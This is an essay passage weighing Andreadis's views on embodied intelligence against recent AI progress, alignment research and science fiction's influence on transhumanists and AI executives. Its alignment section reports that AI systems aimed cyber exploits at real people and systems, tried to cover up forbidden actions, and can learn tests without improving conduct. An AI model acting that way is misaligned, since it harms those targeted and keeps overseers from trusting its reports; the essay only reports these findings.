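Finally, she argues that there are many kinds of intelligence and that people learn much of it through the body, from handling a screwdriver to sensing the mood of a room. She noticed that people who used design software or laboratory kits without traditional training made serious errors and often couldn't judge their own results. If she is right, general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across most fields, isn't a single quantity that an engineer can simply increase.

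### What machines without bodies can do

These arguments were mainly about human brains. In the comments under Vita-More's reply, Andreadis said that people may be able to create other minds, that these "need not be carbon-based", and that a sufficiently complex AI would start feeling emotions as soon as it became conscious. She denied only that humans, "as we have evolved", could thrive or even function well on silicon. She never explained why emotion, which depends heavily on the body in people, should appear in a machine through complexity alone. Because she allowed for other kinds of minds, a brilliant machine without a body wouldn't refute her case against uploading, though it would count against her broader suggestion that knowledge gained without a body is shallow.

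In mathematics, the evidence from 2026 is firmly against that suggestion. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also cites verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check proofs like these line by line, so their depth doesn't depend on a reader's impression.

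Software shows a similar pattern. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

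AI is now also speeding up work on AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving them on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the investigators tentatively credited AI with 80% of the speed-up and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, an intelligence explosion needs this kind of feedback, and it began before anyone had worked out how a brain makes a mind. The memory-chip researcher's attitude has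 therefore worked well for AI engineers, whatever its faults in medicine.

AI models' judgment has lagged behind their other abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They sound a little like Andreadis's untrained users of design software, who could produce work but not assess it. This gap supports her claim that there are many kinds of intelligence, but the models' lack of a body is a poor explanation for it, since judging a philosophical argument takes no more physical skill than writing code. A more likely explanation is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard where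 nobody can quickly say what is correct.

Her argument is stronger for vision. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions chosen because people can answer them, and also found consistent weaknesses.

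These tests exaggerate how often models fail if one treats them as a sample of ordinary life, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also test eyesight more than embodiment, since a person can count mugs without moving. Only 16 of the 544 questions belong to the category for gravity, everyday physics and whether hidden objects still exist, where bodily experience ought to help most. Andreadis could reply that infants learn to see by reaching and crawling. To test that, researchers would have to train two similar models on equal amounts of data and let only one act on what it saw.

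A better reply from her defenders is that language models aren't really bodiless, because they learn from text by people who had bodies, and that text is full of what those people learned by lifting, falling and getting hurt. A model can correctly say that a full cup spills because millions of writers have spilled one. This probably explains much of what models get right about the physical world. But it also weakens much of the original claim, because it means that a mind can acquire the results of having a body second-hand. And it explains less each year, as models prove theorems that no person had proved.

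### Whether niceness can be built in

Andreadis's offhand remark about "niceness" has held up better than most of her comments on machines, though her reason, that nobody can quantify niceness, was wrong. Like parents, engineers can teach niceness without a formula for it. They can show a model examples of good conduct and reward it for behaving similarly.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tried several ways of doing this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training cases were quite unlike the test. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits. So some good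 conduct carries over to new situations, but a good score can mean only that the model has learned the test.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reported that Claude and other AI systems had, among other things, aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had found one method that carried over and one that didn't. But Lindsey described a wider range of behaviour in newer models, so his account is the better guide to how reliable the methods are in practice.

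Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was less gloomy about the models themselves. Posting as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what the median human would want, he said he'd probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models.

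Andreadis's point about measurement is stronger. Researchers can count how often a model lies or breaks a rule in the situations they think to test, but they can't tell from those counts how it will behave in others. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers may catch less by reading it. His team now looks for signs of bad intentions in the network's internal activity. Engineers built these systems without a theory of the mind, but they are finding that they need at least part of one to know whether to trust the systems.

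## How science fiction and its fans spread these ideas

Andreadis thought that transhumanism and parts of science fiction encouraged each other. She never devoted an essay to this claim, but she made it in asides. For example, in *If I Can't Dance*, on Astrogator's Logs, she called cyberpunk the "literary sidekick" of transhumanism.

### Cyberpunk, genes and a Jesuit

Cyberpunk is science fiction about hackers, giant corporations and people who plug their nervous systems into computer networks. Its best-known novel is William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), whose hero loses access to the network and feels imprisoned in his own flesh. The transhumanists' term "meat cage" is much like this, so they plausibly borrowed some of their language from cyberpunk.

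Andreadis objects to what both leave out. She writes that their worlds are grey, with little sound, few scents and hardly any plants or animals. Food and sex arrive "as pills, electric stimuli or IV drips", and people have given up most arts and any science that doesn't enhance individuals. When she hears talk of upgrading to silicon, she thinks of office workers "imagining themselves as Iron Man or Neo", the hero of *The Matrix*.

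This is a fair description of a lot of cyberpunk, but the writers usually made those worlds grey on purpose. Gibson later joked about the "geek rapture". Readers have to go against the intended meaning of his novels to find an ideal in them, and some powerful readers apparently don't read them that way. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes the journalist Sam Freedman, who thinks today's technology leaders see cyberpunk as a prophecy of a world they need to escape.

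Her other example is about genes. In *Miranda Wrongs*, also on Astrogator's Logs, she says that most of the media took the human genome sequence in 2003 to mean "we now know how genes work". She says many science fiction authors put this idea into their books, and people with plans for improving humanity adopted it too. She names no author or book. In her account both groups got the idea from the press, so they would have sounded alike even if neither had read the other.

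For *Science fiction authors' perspectives on human genetic engineering* (2021), Derek So asked 78 authors which ethical issues the genre should explore. They most often mentioned affordability, new social divisions, consent and unforeseen safety risks. Andreadis raises much the same worries. The survey came too late to show what authors believed in 2003, but its respondents don't sound credulous.

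Her claim has better evidence than she gave. The novelist Vinge, who named the Singularity, kept discussing it "in his fiction and elsewhere", as Paul Raven notes in *Singularity season*. In 2011 the critic Neil Easterbrook said science fiction seemed obsessed with steampunk, slipstream and singularity, according to *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

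Raven, who wrote for the science fiction site Futurismic, says in its *Singularity linkage* that Julian May's Galactic Milieu novels "probably primed" his interest in the Singularity. May had reused the Omega Point of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was drawing all minds towards a final union with God. In this case, a religious idea passed through fiction to someone who wrote about the Singularity. Geraci could only infer this kind of influence from parallels between texts. Raven wrote, however, that he could understand the risks but still had to be convinced of the likelihood.

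### What she wanted from science fiction

Andreadis did not object to fiction that recruits people to a cause. In *Scientists Need Science Fiction To Show Reality* (1998), which she expanded by 2003 into *The Double Helix: Why Science Needs Science Fiction*, she says the first book she clearly remembers reading was Jules Verne's *20,000 Leagues under the Sea*. Captain Nemo, a scientist and adventurer, became her model. In Greece she kept her love of science fiction secret because people considered its readers barely respectable.

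Laboratory life disappointed Andreadis. She had expected to work like an architect but found she was supposed to work like a bricklayer, collecting data and leaving bold ideas to famous old men. Science fiction, by contrast, encourages writers to pursue bold ideas. A writer who invents a planet with two suns has to work out its orbit, then how the orbit affects the geology, and then what lives there. One who invents a species with five sexes has to explain how they breed and get along. Andreadis compares this to Einstein's thought experiments, which also begin with "what if?" and follow the consequences.

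When Andreadis was at Harvard, the students in her dormitory fought over the television except when *Star Trek* was on, and they debated whether its inventions could work during the commercial breaks. Years later, colleagues who claimed never to watch the series came to her privately to discuss its science. She later taught a course on astrobiology and space medicine, structured as a voyage on a starship that takes generations to reach its destination.

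Andreadis accepts impossible science in fiction. In *Science Fiction Goes McDonald's*, published in HuffPost in about 2009, she lists mind uploading and faster-than-light travel among the things that break physical law but that first-rate science fiction can still use. She asks only that authors keep to their own rules and respect known science everywhere else.

Many Singularitarians would have liked the ending of *The Double Helix*. Andreadis asks what will give people "a unified vision, something larger than ourselves", and answers that they must go to the stars before an asteroid or the dying Sun kills them. Science will build the ships, she says, but science fiction "will make us want to board them". This is a cosmic destiny with extinction as the alternative. She could reasonably reply that starships are possible and uploading is not, but that would make the disagreement one about engineering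 and biology. She can't fault Singularitarians for inspiring people with stories when she wants science fiction to do the same.

### The attack on "Big Ideas"

Andreadis thinks science fiction reads as if teenagers wrote it for teenagers. In *The Persistent Neoteny of Science Fiction* (2012), which the IEET republished from her blog, she describes this as neoteny, the biological term for keeping juvenile features into adulthood. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, is an example because it breeds without losing its larval gills.

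Andreadis begins with Margaret Atwood, who had angered many fans by saying that she wrote speculative literature and not science fiction. Andreadis calls their reactions tantrums and defends Atwood as a wide-ranging writer who didn't want to be confined. She also thinks Atwood had a point about books that sacrifice character and story to gadgets and "Big Ideas", which she calls "the refuge of the lazy and untalented".

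Andreadis thinks people use the phrase "a story of ideas" in two ways. The weak version is a tautology, because every story contains ideas. The strong version treats a feeble plot, flat characters and clumsy sentences as virtues, and she likens it to "supremacist religious faiths", with acolytes and heretics. A blogger who had often defended such stories partly agrees in Speculative Nonfiction's *Great Piece on the "Literature of Ideas"* (2013), writing that a story that works through its ideas can leave out some of the usual elements, but that this doesn't excuse including them and doing them badly.

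Andreadis blames the childishness mainly on fear of emotion, especially love. She says too many readers and writers think that feelings are for women and get in the way of thought, and she cites Damasio's brain-damaged patients in reply. The essay never mentions the Singularity, but this part is relevant to it because readers who learn from novels that emotion clouds thinking may expect a mind without emotion to think better. The rest of the essay is less relevant because it is about literary quality, and a dreadful novel can still contain a sound forecast.

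The essay also weakens her comparison between Singularitarians and religious believers, because in it she describes fans of Big Ideas in the same religious terms, though they expect neither immortality nor the end of the world. She seems to have used those terms whenever people defended something stubbornly.

A reader's comment on *The Persistent Neoteny of Science Fiction*, an essay on Astrogator's Logs, explains better than the essay itself how the genre might shape its fans. Dylan Fox wrote that as an isolated young man he was baffled by stories about relationships but could follow technical talk because the characters explained it. The heroes were also people who preferred ideas to company. Readers like him grew up to write for other isolated readers, which he called "a self-perpetuating cycle". Fox had since changed his mind about emotion, so not every reader stays in the cycle.

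Another commenter, Jim Fehlinger, offered a counterexample from Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), in which a race of giant brains realises that it lacks something essential and designs successors with emotions restored. Stapledon had made Andreadis's argument decades before Damasio. Fehlinger complained that transhumanists online never talked about Stapledon, which suggests that they took from the genre what suited them.

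### The Stross episode

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family through a Singularity. When it appeared, he told an interviewer that he saw "no real practical stumbling blocks" to connecting brains directly to computers, according to HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*. Strangers then wrote to him assuming he was a zealot. In June 2011 he tried to correct his readers in a blog post, which CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces. The post sums up his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". Stross had taken part in the online discussions of the extropians, an early transhumanist group, since the early 1990s, but he said he wasn't one of them.

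Stross first argues that superintelligence is unlikely because people would have to build machines with human-like minds first, and nobody has much use for those. Human intelligence evolved to keep a primate alive, whereas car buyers want a car that drives well and goes where they tell it to. If researchers did make conscious software, switching it off might count as murder, so governments might restrict the work. He expected machines to become more attentive, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

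He is more open to uploading, which he calls "not obviously impossible unless you are a crude mind/body dualist". But he expects religious people to fight it bitterly, because a working upload would suggest there is no immortal soul. He also suspects that the body and its surroundings would be harder to reproduce than the mind. Third, he discusses the idea that people already live in a computer simulation, which he thinks nobody inside one could test. He doesn't rule out any of the three, but he thinks it is unwise to plan a life around them.

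Stross's first argument has held up poorly. One of his commenters objected that he had considered only AI built on a human template, and developers have since made systems that prove theorems but have none of a primate's needs. Customers also turned out to want machines that pursue a goal for hours without supervision. Stross was closer to the truth about machines that serve people, since companies mostly sell these systems as assistants. But assistants that help design their successors can still start the feedback he dismissed.

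Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) shared Stross's post. The economist Robin Hanson, who enjoyed Stross's novels and had his own doubts about self-improving AI, responded in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*. The IEET took up the post within a week and welcomed a science fiction author's look at the real prospects of something he had written about. Andreadis found the post through Raven. She had no great objection to it until she reached the sentence about dualists, and she answered by reprinting her essay against uploading. Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011) then gave her "the last word" in its round-up.

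Stross and Andreadis agreed more than her answer implies. Both thought the body would be the hard part of uploading, and both used "dualist" as an insult. Stross meant people who think a mind needs something no scan could capture, while Andreadis meant people who hope to upload themselves. She is a good counterexample to his claim that only a dualist would rule out uploading, since she believed that minds are wholly physical and still denied that anyone could survive the process. But he had said only that uploading might be possible, and her argument that the original would die doesn't show that the copy couldn't exist.

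Andreadis and Stross had clashed before over starships. In the HuffPost essay she complained that Stross delighted in "proving" that only deluded people still think about sending crews into space. Each dismissed the future the other favoured as bad science.

Stross had put ideas from transhumanist forums into a novel, and readers treated the novel as a creed. This is the loop between fiction and belief that Andreadis had in mind. But the same blogs and readers also spread his doubts, and hers, within days. In *A week in the unnecessary trenches of futurist philosophies*, Raven apologised for calling the debate a "slap-fight" and concluded that both sides were arguing from positions nobody could yet prove.

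### Fiction as evidence

Andreadis constantly used fiction in her arguments. Her reprinted essay takes its title from the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* and cites *The Matrix* and Richard Morgan's novels as examples of the dream of a new container for the mind. Mostly she tested the stories against biology. She thought *Dollhouse*, a television series about a company that installs new personalities in people, was right that extensive rewiring would erase someone's memories but wrong to show the person walking about competently afterwards. On biological grounds she even rejected the transporters of *Star Trek*, the series her first book was about.

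Andreadis uses Paolo Bacigalupi's "The People of Sand and Slag" as evidence, writing that people without bodies may lose their empathy, "as is shown" in the story. A story can't be evidence for this, because its author decides what happens. Bacigalupi's characters do have bodies, extremely tough ones that can digest sand and regrow limbs, and they end up eating a dog they had kept as a pet. If the story were evidence, it would count against the improved biological bodies that Andreadis favoured. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had warned fellow futurists against generalising from fictional evidence.

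### The Culture novels and the AI companies

The leaders of today's AI companies talk openly about science fiction, and the author they mention most is Iain M. Banks. His Culture novels describe a distant civilisation without money or compulsory work, in which vastly superior machines called Minds look after everyone. Boucher and McAvan collect the leaders' tributes to Banks. Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after machines achieve general intelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited one of them, *The Player of Games*, in a 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. The evidence linking Sam Altman of OpenAI to Banks is weaker, because it comes largely from commentators who compare his company's vision with the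 Culture.

Boucher and McAvan say that this influence is not "strictly determinative", but they think the novels give executives a ready-made picture that justifies what they already want to do. The Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, does evil so that good will come of it, and Boucher and McAvan fear that the industry excuses present harm in the same way. Their evidence shows that these men admire Banks and use him to explain themselves, but it can't show that they would have acted differently without him, and many people read Banks without starting an AI company. The strongest evidence is Hassabis's word "formative", because it is a claim about his own development.

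Andreadis mentions Banks only as a writer in decline. In the 2012 essay she cites his latest books as examples of emotional crudity, and in the comments she says he had become too famous for anyone to edit him properly. Her picture of bodiless grey worlds doesn't fit the Culture, whose citizens enjoy drugs, sex and parties for centuries. Her remark that a post-Singularity AI takes the place of a god fits much better. The journalist Timothy Cross, whom Boucher and McAvan quote, calls the Culture's Minds "mostly benevolent gods".

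Some scholars think fiction protects readers from this sort of belief. *The Ridicule of Time*, a chapter on science fiction and the posthuman, argues that the conventions of fiction remind readers that a future is provisional, whereas scientists' predictions lack that safeguard. A literary scholar writing for Metanexus adds that good science fiction restores the complexity that transhumanists strip away. This may be true of careful readers, but billionaires have embraced Banks's fiction even though he was a socialist who detested the very rich.

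Stross has come to share something like Andreadis's complaint. According to Boucher and McAvan, he wrote in 2023 that Silicon Valley's billionaires had grown up on American science fiction, had mistaken cautionary tales for a road map, and were now trying to make them come true.

### Whether an origin in fiction counts against an idea

The forecast of a Singularity could be true even if science fiction and its fans helped spread it. The physicist Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and working bombs were later built. When Stross traced similar hopes to a Russian Orthodox philosopher, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* complained that Stross never said what followed from the comparison, and asked for "some talk of evidence".

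In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen introduced Vinge as a science fiction author and then ignored the fact. He split the Singularity into steps and asked how likely each one was. For the first, the arrival of human-level AI, he thought any probability between 10% and 90% was reasonable. He had trouble taking 1% seriously, because justifying it would require an insight into human thought that nobody had.

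Fiction can still mislead people, because added details can make an event seem more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. The first cannot be more likely, since the second includes it, but the earthquake makes a better story. A future like the Culture has the same appeal. It requires machines to become superintelligent, to be kind, to remain kind, and to leave people with lives they enjoy. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be only 41%.
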